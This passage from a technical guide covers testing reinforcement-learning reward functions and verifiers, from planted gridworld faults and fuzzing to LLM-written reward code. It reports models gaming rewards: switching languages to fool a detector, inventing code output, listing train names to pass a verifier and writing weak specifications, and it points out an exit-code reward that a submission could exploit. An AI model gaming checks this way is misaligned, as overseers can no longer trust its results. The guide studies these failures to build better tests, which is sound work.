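    if next_state.at_checkpoint:
        r += 1.0
    if next_state.done:
        r += 1.0 if next_state.reached_goal else -0.5
    return r
```

The goal is five cells up and five to the right of the start, and the pit is two cells to the right of the start. The simulator numbers its actions 0 for up, 1 for right, 2 for down, 3 for left and 4 for staying put. A state has the fields `distance` (the number of steps to the goal, which is 8 in the pit), `at_checkpoint`, `at_goal`, `in_pit` and `done`, which is true once the episode has terminated.

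| Fault | Effect | Cheapest test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action index, `STAY = 0` | Charges for moving up instead of waiting | Property test |
| Missing field, `reached_goal` | Crashes when an episode terminates | Dummy input with a terminal state |
| Repeatable checkpoint bonus | Each lap gains 0.2 | Hand-built trajectory |
| Nonzero potential in the pit | Falling in earns about 0.2 in shaping | Property test |
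| Step penalty of 0.2 | The pit returns more than the direct route | Hand-built trajectory |

One fault can hide another. As long as laps earn the most reward, a test that checks only the highest-scoring behaviour won't show that the pit also earns more than the direct route. The tests therefore have to be run again after every repair.

### Syntax checks and dummy inputs

A syntax check parses the file without running it. An interface check calls the function once to confirm that it accepts the expected arguments and returns a single finite number. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a system that applies such checks to reward functions written by a language model and sends failures back to the model for repair.

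The faulty program passes both checks because Python looks up a field only when it executes the line that uses it, and an ordinary step from the start cell never reaches the line that uses `reached_goal`. A step into the goal or the pit stops the program with an error, so the dummy inputs should include a step into every possible ending. If the training code catches such errors and substitutes a reward of 0, training continues without the completion bonus or the failure penalty, and the agent fails to learn. Calling the function twice with the same arguments also helps, since different results reveal a hidden variable.

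Code from a language model or an unknown contributor should run in a sandbox, an isolated process with no access to other files or the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a teaching example that runs a model's program against tests in a separate process, with a three-second limit. According to a comment in the code, a production system also needs a hardened sandbox, resource limits, network isolation and a security review. The example's reward depends only on the process's exit code, so a submission that exits with code 0 while Python is importing it would earn the full reward before any test runs.

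### Static analysis of the parsed code

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it also covers branches that the dummy inputs miss. Python's `ast` module turns a program into a tree of expressions that another program can search. This function lists every field that the reward code reads from a state but the state class doesn't define:

```python
import ast, dataclasses

def unknown_fields(source, state_class):
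    known = {f.name for f in dataclasses.fields(state_class)}
    return sorted({node.attr for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source))
                   if isinstance(node, ast.Attribute)
                   and isinstance(node.value, ast.Name)
                   and node.value.id in ("state", "next_state")
                   and node.attr not in known})
```

For the faulty program it returns `['reached_goal']`. Another rule could flag action numbers that the programmer typed in instead of importing from the simulator. It would flag `STAY = 0`, but a reader would still have to look up what 0 means.

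*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for a fuller audit. It uses static analysis to examine 174 Python programs, written by a language model, that choose the actions of a simulated steel rolling mill. The analysis has 29 checks in 8 categories. Although the programs are control code rather than reward code, most of the checks have a natural counterpart for reward functions.

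| Category | Checks | Fault in control code | Counterpart in reward code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 4 | Wrong signature, missing return, global state | A bonus flag in a global variable |
| Security | 6 | Imports, file access, running text as code | The same |
| Action mask | 3 | Ignoring which actions are allowed | Action numbers that differ from the simulator's |
| Bounds | 3 | Output outside the allowed range | Rewards that the training code will clip |
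| Division | 2 | Unguarded division | An infinite or undefined reward |
| Inputs | 4 | Ignoring critical measurements | An outcome that no term reads |
| Return paths | 3 | Unreachable code, no fallback | An ending for which the function returns nothing |
| Control logic | 4 | Constant output | A term that never changes |

The next stage, interval analysis, carries the range of each input through the arithmetic. In the gridworld, for example, a distance between 0 and 13 gives a potential between −0.3 and 1. The following two stages define 11 requirements for the mill and try to prove them with Z3, a solver that either finds an input that violates a requirement or shows that none exists. The last stage uses random tests to check what Z3 cannot decide. Z3 proved three safety requirements for all 174 programs, and the whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program. The same method could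 prove statements about the reward for a single step, but proving statements about returns would also require a model of the environment.

Siboni and colleagues found five faults in the audit tool itself when they ran it on all the programs. One fault made the tool use outdated values, so Z3 "proved" for 63 programs that a thicker slab gets a larger reduction. After the correction, Z3 could not decide this requirement for any program. Another check compared a formula with itself, so every program passed, but only 98 passed the corrected version. Before a tool is used to check reward code, it should therefore be able to find planted faults like the five in the gridworld program.

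### Property tests

A property test generates many inputs and checks a statement that should hold for all of them. These two expose the wrong action index and the nonzero potential:

```python
def test_waiting_costs_most(s):                 # any non-terminal state
    r = [reward(s, a, s) for a in range(5)]
    assert r.index(min(r)) == env.STAY

def test_shaping_total(states, gamma):          # one terminated episode
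    total = sum(gamma**t * shaping(a, b)
                for t, (a, b) in enumerate(zip(states, states[1:])))
    assert abs(total + potential(states[0])) < 1e-6
```

The first test keeps both states the same and varies only the action, so any difference in reward comes from the action. It takes the number for staying from the simulator. In the faulty program, moving up has the lowest reward, and the test fails.

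The second test checks that the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) in every terminated episode, as the telescoping sum implies. Φ is 0 at the start cell, so the total should be 0. Every episode that reaches the goal passes, but going straight into the pit gives 0.99² × 0.2 = 0.196, so the test episodes must include every kind of ending. The test should also read γ from the training configuration so that it catches an omitted discount factor, which would make the direct route total about 0.04.

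Tests of bounds and signs are easy to write but find fewer faults. Once the missing field is corrected, every reward in the program lies between −1 and 1, so a test for that range passes despite the other four faults. Entering the goal earns −0.1, but the negative sign alone doesn't prove a fault, because a correct shaping term can also make the last step's reward negative. A sign test should therefore check the outcome terms without the shaping.

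Random inputs can miss a fault that occurs only in a narrow range. Siboni and colleagues ran each program on 200 random inputs and seven edge cases. Their best program passed a test of whether a thicker slab gets a larger reduction. Yet in one setting it gives a reduction of 2.0 millimetres at a thickness of 7.00 millimetres, and only 0.7 millimetres at 7.05.

### Hand-built trajectories as unit tests

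In the gridworld, a test built from five ranked runs is enough to expose the remaining two faults:

```python
def test_order():
    g = {name: total_reward(run) for name, run in RUNS.items()}
    assert g["direct"] > g["lap_then_goal"] > max(g["laps"], g["still"])
    assert min(g["laps"], g["still"]) > g["pit"]
```

Here `total_reward` adds up the rewards without shaping or discounting. The table starts with the program after the first three repairs (action index, field name and potential), and each later column adds one more change.

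| Run | First three repairs | No checkpoint bonus | Step penalty 0.01, failure penalty 1 | No charge for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One lap, then the goal | −0.8 | −1.8 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 25 laps | 5.0 | −20.0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Standing still to step 100 | −30.0 | −30.0 | −11.00 | −1.00 |
| Straight into the pit | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.02 | −1.02 |
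| Test result | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

In the first column, circling has by far the highest return. Giving the bonus only once wouldn't be enough, because one lap followed by the goal would still return −0.8 and beat the direct route. Deleting the bonus removes the incentive to circle, but the pit then has the highest return. The earlier formula for the required success rate gives 1.005 for these numbers, so quitting has a higher return even for an agent that never fails.

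With the step and failure penalties recommended earlier, the direct route scores highest, but the test still fails because of an accidental fault. The 0.1 penalty for waiting adds up to 10 over a whole episode, which makes falling into the pit score higher than standing still. The step penalty already discourages waiting, so the programmer can delete the waiting penalty.

### Solving a small model exactly

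The hand-built test covers only runs that someone thought of. In a small environment, value iteration covers all of them. It repeatedly updates the value of each state to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value:

```python
def solve(states, actions, step, gamma, sweeps=2000):
    V = {s: 0.0 for s in states}            # terminal states stay at 0
    for _ in range(sweeps):
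        for s in states:
            if not s.done:
                V[s] = max(reward(s, a, n) + gamma * V[n]
                           for a in actions for n in [step(s, a)])
    return V
```

The best action in each state is the one that attains the maximum. With the first three repairs in place and γ = 0.99, the best policy from the start is to go to the checkpoint and wait there, which the hand-built test did not include. The code gives the bonus at every step that ends on the checkpoint, not only on arrival, so waiting yields 0.7 per step. The return is about 70, compared with about 5 for circling forever. Without the checkpoint bonus, the best policy is to enter the pit, which returns −0.89, while the direct route returns −1.00. From one cell further up, however, going to the goal is better than turning back to the pit, so a test whose episodes all began there would miss the fault.

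For a robot or a game, the programmer can find the best policy in a small version of the environment with the same reward terms, but this will expose a fault only if the small version includes the feature that the agent would exploit. A small version of CoastRunners without reappearing targets would not reveal that the agent can keep scoring without finishing the race.

### Searching for high-reward failures

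When the environment is too large to solve, a reviewer can search for failed runs with high returns. The search generates many runs, discards the successful ones, and varies the failures with the highest returns to produce the next batch. This requires a measure of success separate from the reward, such as whether a boat in a racing game crossed the finish line. If a failed run has a higher return than a typical successful run, the reviewer has found a specification error. Finding no such run is only weak evidence that the reward is correct, since the search covers a tiny fraction of the possible runs.

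This kind of search takes little computation for verifiers because a run is a single piece of text. Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs to find the ones it handles wrongly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed verifiers for mathematical answers, calls to external tools in the JSON data format, and short Python programs. He planted common mistakes in one version of each verifier, wrote a stricter version for comparison, and gave both the same generated outputs. For example, the faulty mathematics verifier accepted the first number anywhere in a response, and the faulty code verifier accepted a program that merely printed the expected result.

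The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that a verifier accepts. Over ten sets of generated outputs, it averaged 83 per cent for the faulty mathematics verifier, 87 per cent for the tool-call verifier and 56 per cent for the code verifier. The strict versions accepted no wrong outputs. Ray then added the missing checks one at a time.

| Verifier | Check added | False-positive rate (%) |
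|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None | 83.3 |
| | Require a marked final answer | 23.3 |
| | Reject contradictory answers | 23.3 |
| | Compare numbers tightly | 0 |
| Tool calls | None | 87.4 |
| | Check the tool's name | 74.8 |
| | Check the argument values | 37.4 |
| | Reject extra fields | 24.8 |
| | Reject duplicate fields | 12.4 |
| | Accept nothing but one JSON object | 0 |
| Code | None | 55.0 |
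| | Ignore printed output | 26.0 |
| | Add hidden tests | 0 |

These rates don't estimate how often real verifiers fail, because Ray planted the mistakes and designed the outputs to trigger them. The tool-call and code sets also contained no correct outputs, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored perfectly on them. A fuzzing set should include correct answers in unusual but valid forms.

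Ray also tested existing open-source verifiers. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs. All 10 mentioned the correct value somewhere in the text without giving it as the final answer. Whether this is a bug depends on what the task requires. A stricter verifier built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, and both accepted all 40 correct outputs. A third, jsonschema, also accepted no wrong outputs, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so this result doesn't show how well it checks valid JSON.

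A simple search that receives only the reward finds such mistakes quickly. In 94 of 100 trials, it needed at most two attempts to find a response template, from a fixed pool, that the faulty mathematics verifier wrongly accepted. When a basic learning algorithm adjusted the choice of templates, the average reward from that verifier reached 0.97, while the strict verifier accepted only 17 per cent of the same responses. Ray did not train a language model, so these experiments show only that reward feedback can lead a search to such mistakes.

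### What verifier errors do to training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models with deliberately faulty verifiers. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, and training with a correct verifier raised the success rate from about 0.2 to 0.9. Random errors in the verifier only slowed learning. Always rejecting correct answers in a common format also only slowed it, because the models learned to avoid the format. Even rejecting every answer in English only delayed progress, because one model switched to Chinese and the other inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

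Consistently accepting certain wrong answers did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer close to the correct one, almost every response earned the reward by about step 50, and the model stopped improving. When it accepted any response containing "Certainly", the model also stopped improving but still reasoned mostly correctly. When the accepted word was "python" instead, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the model had started to write Python-like code and make up the code's output.

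Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the behaviour that usually accompanies the keyword. They averaged the advantage that responses containing the keyword receive under a correct verifier. If a keyword is common before training and this average is negative, rewarding it reinforces behaviour that leads to wrong answers, and performance collapses. If the average is positive, performance tends to level off.

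A verifier's false-positive rate before training doesn't predict how training will turn out. In one experiment, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers than a version that accepted near misses on both sides, yet the models trained with it did worse. Using a correct verifier at every tenth step largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using one at every second step.

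*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with a more natural fault. Its tasks describe a set of trains and ask for a rule that separates the eastbound ones from the rest, such as "carries a red car". A verifier that only checks the answer against the given trains also accepts a list of the eastbound trains' names. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and applied the same answer again, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. This is a property test for a verifier, since a change that doesn't affect correctness shouldn't affect the reward.

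Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model were trained for about 500 steps each, one with the simple verifier as its reward and the other with the renaming test. For the first copy, the reward kept rising after about step 250 while the score under the renaming test levelled off, and the gap between the two scores reached about 3.5 points out of 10. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.

Among finished models, GPT-5-nano used such shortcuts in 368 of 1,000 tasks and GPT-5 in 4. The models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without verifiable rewards used none. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two training runs, because Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI's models were trained, and because two of the three OLMo models trained with verifiable rewards also used no shortcuts. However, the comparison between training runs covers only one model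 and one kind of task.

Faults in a real test suite can do much less harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or about a hundred additional ones. After 400 steps, the main model did only 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks when trained with the stricter tests, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. Most of the wrong programs that passed the original tests contained mistakes that the untrained model already made.

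The results may differ because a keyword or a list of names works on every task, while a wrong program that passes weak tests earns a reward only on its own task. Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training could produce a different result.

Zhang's audit before training is worth copying. For each task, he generated 16 solutions with the untrained model and measured what share of the solutions that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. That share predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9 per cent of the rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1 per cent on the others.

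### Checking and deriving rewards with formal logic

Formal methods can use a proof instead of testing a sample of inputs. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) uses them to find programming tasks whose tests contradict the written description, so that only a program that does the wrong thing can pass. One language model agent writes a formal specification from the description without seeing the tests, another translates the tests, and a third connects the two. The proof checker Lean then verifies that no program can satisfy both.

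The system was evaluated on 349 tasks whose tests had been altered to create contradictions. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, it proved a contradiction in 51 per cent of runs and found one without a proof in another 6 per cent. It wrongly cleared 8 per cent and left 35 per cent undecided. A majority vote of five judgements by the same model wrongly cleared 40 per cent, though it raised fewer false alarms on unaltered tasks (2.3 per cent, against 6.0 per cent for the system). In 22 real cases from public software projects, the system found nine contradictions, cleared one task and left twelve undecided.

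The proof applies to the translations, which may not match the original description and tests. Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 of the proofs by hand and judged the translation faithful in 52. A proof checker used as a reward also accepts the vacuous specifications described earlier. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model exploited this by writing weak specifications. To counter this, the researchers added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference.

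Another approach derives the reward from a logical formula, so nobody has to write the reward terms by hand. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compiles formulas about how measurements should behave over time into reward machines. For example, a formula might require a temperature to drop below a limit within ten seconds. The paper proves that a policy with the highest total reward satisfies the formula with probability 1. Training may not find such a policy, and the machine's finite memory can become a bottleneck when a formula creates many obligations at once.

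*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that reward machines are only as expressive as regular expressions, whereas linear temporal logic can also describe infinite behaviour, such as endlessly returning to a charging station. Deriving the reward from a formula prevents many coding mistakes, but the formula can still be wrong. If it requires three parcels on the shelf but doesn't mention damage, the robot may still crack them.

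### Where the expected answer comes from

Apart from checks that the code runs, all these tests compare the reward function with an independent statement of what the designer wanted, such as the simulator's list of actions, a ranking of runs or a stricter verifier. If a programmer copies the expected values from the reward code, the test will pass even if the code is wrong. Similarly, a language model that misunderstands a task may write a faulty reward function and tests that the function passes.

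*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes how checking code written by a model can run without testing what the task requires. Code-as-Monitor, for example, confirms that each generated check runs, but not that it fits the task. Eureka, by contrast, ranks its generated reward functions by a separate measure of success that comes with the environment.

An independent check can also be wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model that had failed the additional tests, and could confirm only 48 per cent as incorrect. In many of the others, the additional tests had rejected acceptable code or used invalid inputs. When two verifiers disagree, either could be the one that needs attention.

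The stated requirements may also be incomplete. The best steel-rolling program found by Siboni and colleagues passed its audit without errors but failed to finish 5 of 42 jobs outside the conditions used to develop it. In one failed job, a tiny rounding difference made the program request a reduction of 0.5 millimetres. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 millimetre, so the program repeated the request until the episode ended. The 11 requirements did not include making progress, and one more line would have caught the fault.

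In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward function stays effective as models become more capable, partly because people never fully specify what they want. This is a serious problem for general programming, where nobody can list every requirement in advance. The problem doesn't apply to the gridworld, because the exact solution already shows what the most capable agent would do.

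## Reward code written by language models, and what short training runs reveal

The tests described so far check a reward function without training an agent. When a language model writes the reward code, most systems also train a policy with each version and pass the results back to the model. They measure each policy's success with a task score that is separate from the reward, such as the share of episodes in which a robot reaches its goal. Many of these training runs are probe runs, which are much shorter than the final one.

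### How Eureka searches for reward code

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the loop that most of these systems still use. It searches for the reward function R that maximises F(A(R)), where A is the training procedure, A(R) is the policy it produces, and F is the task score. A reward function counts as good if it leads to a high task score, whatever its code contains.

1. The prompt contains a plain-language description of the task and the environment's source code without its reward function. A script first cuts the code down to the parts that define the state and action variables.
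2. GPT-4 independently writes 16 reward functions, each of which returns its components separately as well as their total. Some contain bugs, but even if half of all attempts failed, the chance of 16 failures would be 1 in 65,536.
3. Eureka trains a policy with each program that runs and measures its task score.
4. It keeps the program with the highest task score.
5. It writes a summary that lists the value of every component, and the task score, at several points during training. This can reveal a component that never changes and so gives the agent nothing to learn from.
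6. GPT-4 receives the best program and the summary, and writes 16 revisions.

Eureka runs five searches for each task, and each search produces 80 programs over five rounds. Its programs beat the benchmarks' hand-written reward functions on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks. When the summary left out the component values, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. However, Eureka selected its programs using the same task score that was used to compare them with the human designs. The comparison therefore shows that the search raises this score, but not whether the robots moved well in ways the score doesn't cover.

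An example program in the paper contains a fault of this kind. It controls a robot hand that should turn an object to a target orientation, and includes a penalty for spinning the object too fast. In simplified form, the code is:

```python
spin_penalty = exp(-5.0 * (speed - 0.5)) if speed > 0.5 else 0.0
total = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * distance - 0.2 * spin_penalty
```

Above the threshold, the penalty on the object's spin speed shrinks as the speed rises, from 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 to about 0.001 at 1.5, so the agent earns more by spinning the object faster. The search eliminates a line of reward code like this only if a program without it reaches a higher task score. A property test that raises the speed and checks that the reward falls would find the fault immediately.

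### Later systems

*Text2Reward* (2023) replaces the environment's source code with a compact description in the style of Python classes. A person can watch the trained policy and ask for changes in plain language.

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CARD, which writes one reward program at a time. It used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. Before training with a revised program, CARD uses the program to score stored runs from earlier rounds. If too few successful runs score above the failed ones, CARD skips the training and has the language model revise the program again.

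This check resembles the comparison of whole trajectories but uses the average reward per step instead of the sum. Sun and colleagues chose the average because failed runs tend to last longer and can accumulate more reward. But the average hides errors that depend on episode length. In the gridworld with a completion bonus of 10 and a survival bonus of 0.2, the direct route earns 1.2 per step and standing still earns 0.2. This reward function would pass CARD's check, although standing still returns 20 in total and the direct route returns 12. A step penalty of 2 would also pass, although the pit then returns −4 and the direct route −10.

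More recent systems differ mainly in how many programs they keep and how they choose between them. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidates in a search tree so it can return to older programs. *R^2E* (2026) runs language models in parallel in different roles, whereas Eureka samples repeatedly from one model with no separate roles. REvolve keeps several groups of programs and combines the better ones. RDA uses a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, to rate how far the policy completed each part of the task.

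*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) rebuilt 14 methods in one framework and compared six of them on four sets of simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions, and every search except CARD's trained 40 policies. REvolve did best on three of the four sets and RDA on the fourth, while the other methods were hard to tell apart. The researchers then added simple features to RDA to make two new methods, ERA-S and ERA-U. These ranked first and second over all 21 tasks, even though ERA-U never uses the task score.

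| System | What it keeps after a round | What it uses to judge programs |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | The best program | Task score |
| Text2Reward | Its only program | A person's comments |
| CARD | Its only program | Stored runs, then training results |
| REvolve | Several groups of programs | Human preferences, or the task score in an automated version |
| RF-Agent | A tree of programs | Task score |
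| RDA and ERA-U | The best program | A vision-language model's rating |
| ERA-S | The best program | The benchmark's own reward |

The same study tested 30 features of such systems one by one, and only four clearly helped. These were judging each policy at the point in training where its own reward peaked, selecting by task success, summarising the feedback, and showing the language model its last four exchanges. Feedback on individual components had no clear benefit, which conflicts with Eureka's result. The two studies used different tasks, learning algorithms and language models, so it is uncertain how much this feedback helps a model. A person can still use it to narrow the search for a faulty line.

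Further rounds didn't usually bring the programs closer to the benchmark's own reward function either. On ten robot-arm tasks, the EPIC distance between the two fell significantly over five rounds in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. A program from a late round may train a better policy, but a reviewer has no reason to consider it a more accurate description of the task.

### Errors that the task score misses

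Selecting reward functions by task score removes a specification error only if the error lowers that score. Suppose the warehouse robot's task score is the number of parcels on the shelf minus a small penalty for time. One candidate reward function subtracts 2 for a cracked parcel, and another ignores damage. The second produces a faster robot, so the search discards the first, which protects the parcels. Generating more candidates doesn't help, because a larger batch contains more ways to raise the score while harming things the score doesn't measure.

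*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports real cases of unintended incentives, which two of its authors found by watching trained policies. Of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid, 9 earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place earned about as much, so the learning algorithm wasn't the cause. In another benchmark, a robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well even though at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

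People can't reliably spot such failures on video either. The raters' judgement of whether a policy had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark score for robot arms (0.78), but poorly for care robots (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). Videos don't show contact force, for example. Two raters are too few to estimate how often policies misbehave, but evidence such as a force of 3 kilonewtons doesn't depend on their judgement.

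A new task may have no task score, and *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* points out that Eureka depends on an existing one. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) replaced the score with a vision-language model that compares pairs of racing agents and a person's comments on the best agent in each round. Before training, a filter uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to keep the reward programs that best match earlier preferences. The filter also averages rewards over steps, though this matters less in a long race than in a task the agent can end early. Their search produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with a reward function written by experts.

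A model that judges videos can also make mistakes. In the *Bird's-Eye View* study, the judge scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers noticed only when they watched the clips. *EvoNav* (2026), a system for robot navigation, gives the language model several raw measurements for each policy instead of a ranking, which makes it easier to see when improving one outcome worsens another.

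Human comments can also correct an incomplete task score. In an experiment with Eureka, a person described in words how a humanoid's running should change. The resulting policy was slower than the one with the best task score, but its gait was safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

Another precaution is to limit what the generated code can change. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that Eureka and Text2Reward produce unrestricted reward code, so a bad program can change which policy is best. It recommends that the language model supply only a potential function, from which ordinary code computes the shaping term. Someone who knows the task still has to supply the outcome reward.

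### Three kinds of faulty reward code

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, ask why generated reward functions fail and whether probe runs can help repair them. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping terms for nine gridworld tasks and trained the agents with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. In one task, DoorKey, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. KeyCorridor is a similar task with rooms along a corridor, and in LavaGap the agent must cross a room without touching lava. They also tested four continuous-control tasks.

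They found two common types of failure and a rarer third:

- **Reward flooding:** Small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One program for DoorKey-8×8, the version on an 8-by-8 grid, gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task in about 5 per cent of episodes.
- **Misread interface:** The program misinterprets action numbers or reads fields that don't exist. In MiniGrid, the toolkit behind these tasks, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward, but some programs treated the numbers as compass directions.
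- **Weak shaping:** The bonuses are too small to guide the agent. This type is hard to distinguish from slow learning.

Interface errors depend heavily on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues listed every action and field in the prompt, all the reward functions they evaluated passed the interface checks.

Similar faults occur in rewards for training language models. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generated 50 reward functions, three of which produced far worse models than the basic reward did. One subtracted 1 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the model's reasoning and added 1 otherwise, which penalises most derivations that reach the right answer. Another added 3 for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, whether or not the answer was right. The paper attributes the failures to a missing correctness condition,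 which fits these two. But the third gave its bonus of 5 only if the answer was correct and the reasoning was at most 30 words long, and the trained model still got 1,270 of 1,319 questions wrong.

### Rules for reading a probe run

Wang and colleagues test each reward function in a probe run of 500 episodes, versus 3,000 for the final training. They then apply three rules to the results to generate warnings. The shaped reward in these rules is the agent's total reward for an episode, including the shaping terms.

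| Warning | Mean shaped reward | Success rate | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible reward hacking | Above 0.5 | Below 20% | None |
| Weak shaping | Below 0.1 | Below 10% | None |
| Plateau | Any | 10% to 70% | Over 1,000 episodes, with a gain of less than 5 points |

The language model receives its previous code, the measurements, any warnings, and a fixed list of common failures to avoid. It can revise the code up to three times, but stops earlier if a probe reaches a 95 per cent success rate.

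The first rule flags the circling agent, whose reward passes 0.5 after 26 steps forward in an episode. But the threshold is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling them all raises a mean of 0.3 to 0.6. The rule can also flag a sound reward function. If the function gives 0.5 for picking up the key and 0.5 for opening the door, an agent that has learned both steps but not yet how to reach the goal has a shaped reward of 1 and a success rate of 0.

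The rules can miss real flooding too. In the paper's worked example, the first program for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.01 for each step with the key in hand, so holding it for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. Its probe had a success rate of 29 per cent, too high for the first rule to apply. Two revisions raised this to 67 and then 78 per cent, and a third led to 99 per cent in the final training. None of the three rules applied at any of these stages by the published thresholds. The model improved the code using only the measurements and the fixed list.

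### Results with and without refinement

The table gives average success rates over ten seeds, which are the starting numbers for the random choices in each run.

| Task | No shaping | Generated once | Refined after probes | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
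| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Generated rewards helped most in tasks with a clear sequence of subgoals that the agent would rarely complete by chance. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better without shaping, so every probe should include a run with the outcome reward alone. Results for code generated once also varied widely around their averages. On DoorKey-8×8, the standard deviation was 47 points because some programs worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

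The refined version differs from the single attempt in its prompt, its feedback and its total number of training episodes. Further experiments on two tasks separate the effects of some of these factors.

| Procedure | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One attempt, with as many episodes as refinement | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three independent attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
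| Revision with measurements only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision with measurements and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision with measurements, the list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Measurements alone did little, and on KeyCorridor they produced a lower result than a single attempt. The fixed list of failure types recovered much of the difference. The warnings added another 10 and 16 points, but with ten seeds neither gain is distinguishable from chance. Most of the gain on DoorKey-8×8 comes from a single seed, which reached 1 per cent success without the warnings and 100 per cent with them.

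Wang and colleagues also removed one rule at a time, using three seeds. Without the hacking rule, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71 to 100 per cent, which they attribute to false alarms that led the model to damage good code. This explanation is plausible, but averages over three seeds are unreliable. In the same test, removing the plateau rule lowered success from 71 to 18 per cent, even though that rule needs more than 1,000 episodes and so could never have applied in a 500-episode probe. In the other small experiments, the default procedure's average on KeyCorridor ranged from 35 to 55 per cent, well below the 86.7 per cent in the main results.

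In the strictest comparison, the single attempt had a full description of the interface and the same list of failures. The refined version started from the same program and used the same seed.

| Language model | Task | One attempt | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
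| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Refinement had the higher average in five of the six rows, but none of the differences was significant after correcting for six comparisons. Ten seeds are enough to detect only large effects, so this doesn't show that refinement is useless. In the Opus 5 comparison on KeyCorridor, refinement improved four seeds and left six unchanged. With only four changes, the exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.125, so the result could not have been significant even without the correction.

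In another test, Haiku 4.5 wrote two programs and revised the better one twice using only measurements. With the same number of calls and episodes, this search averaged 98.4 per cent on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7 per cent on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6 and 46.5 per cent for refinement with warnings. Neither difference is statistically clear. A complete interface description, a list of known failures and several candidates are therefore the first things to provide, and automatic warnings are optional.

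### Why the rules misfire on locomotion

HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated robot locomotion tasks, have no point at which they count as done, so the software reported a success rate of 0 for every policy, even though the shaped reward was about 2,000 per episode. This combination triggered a warning of possible reward hacking on every probe, and the language model responded by deleting shaping terms that had worked.

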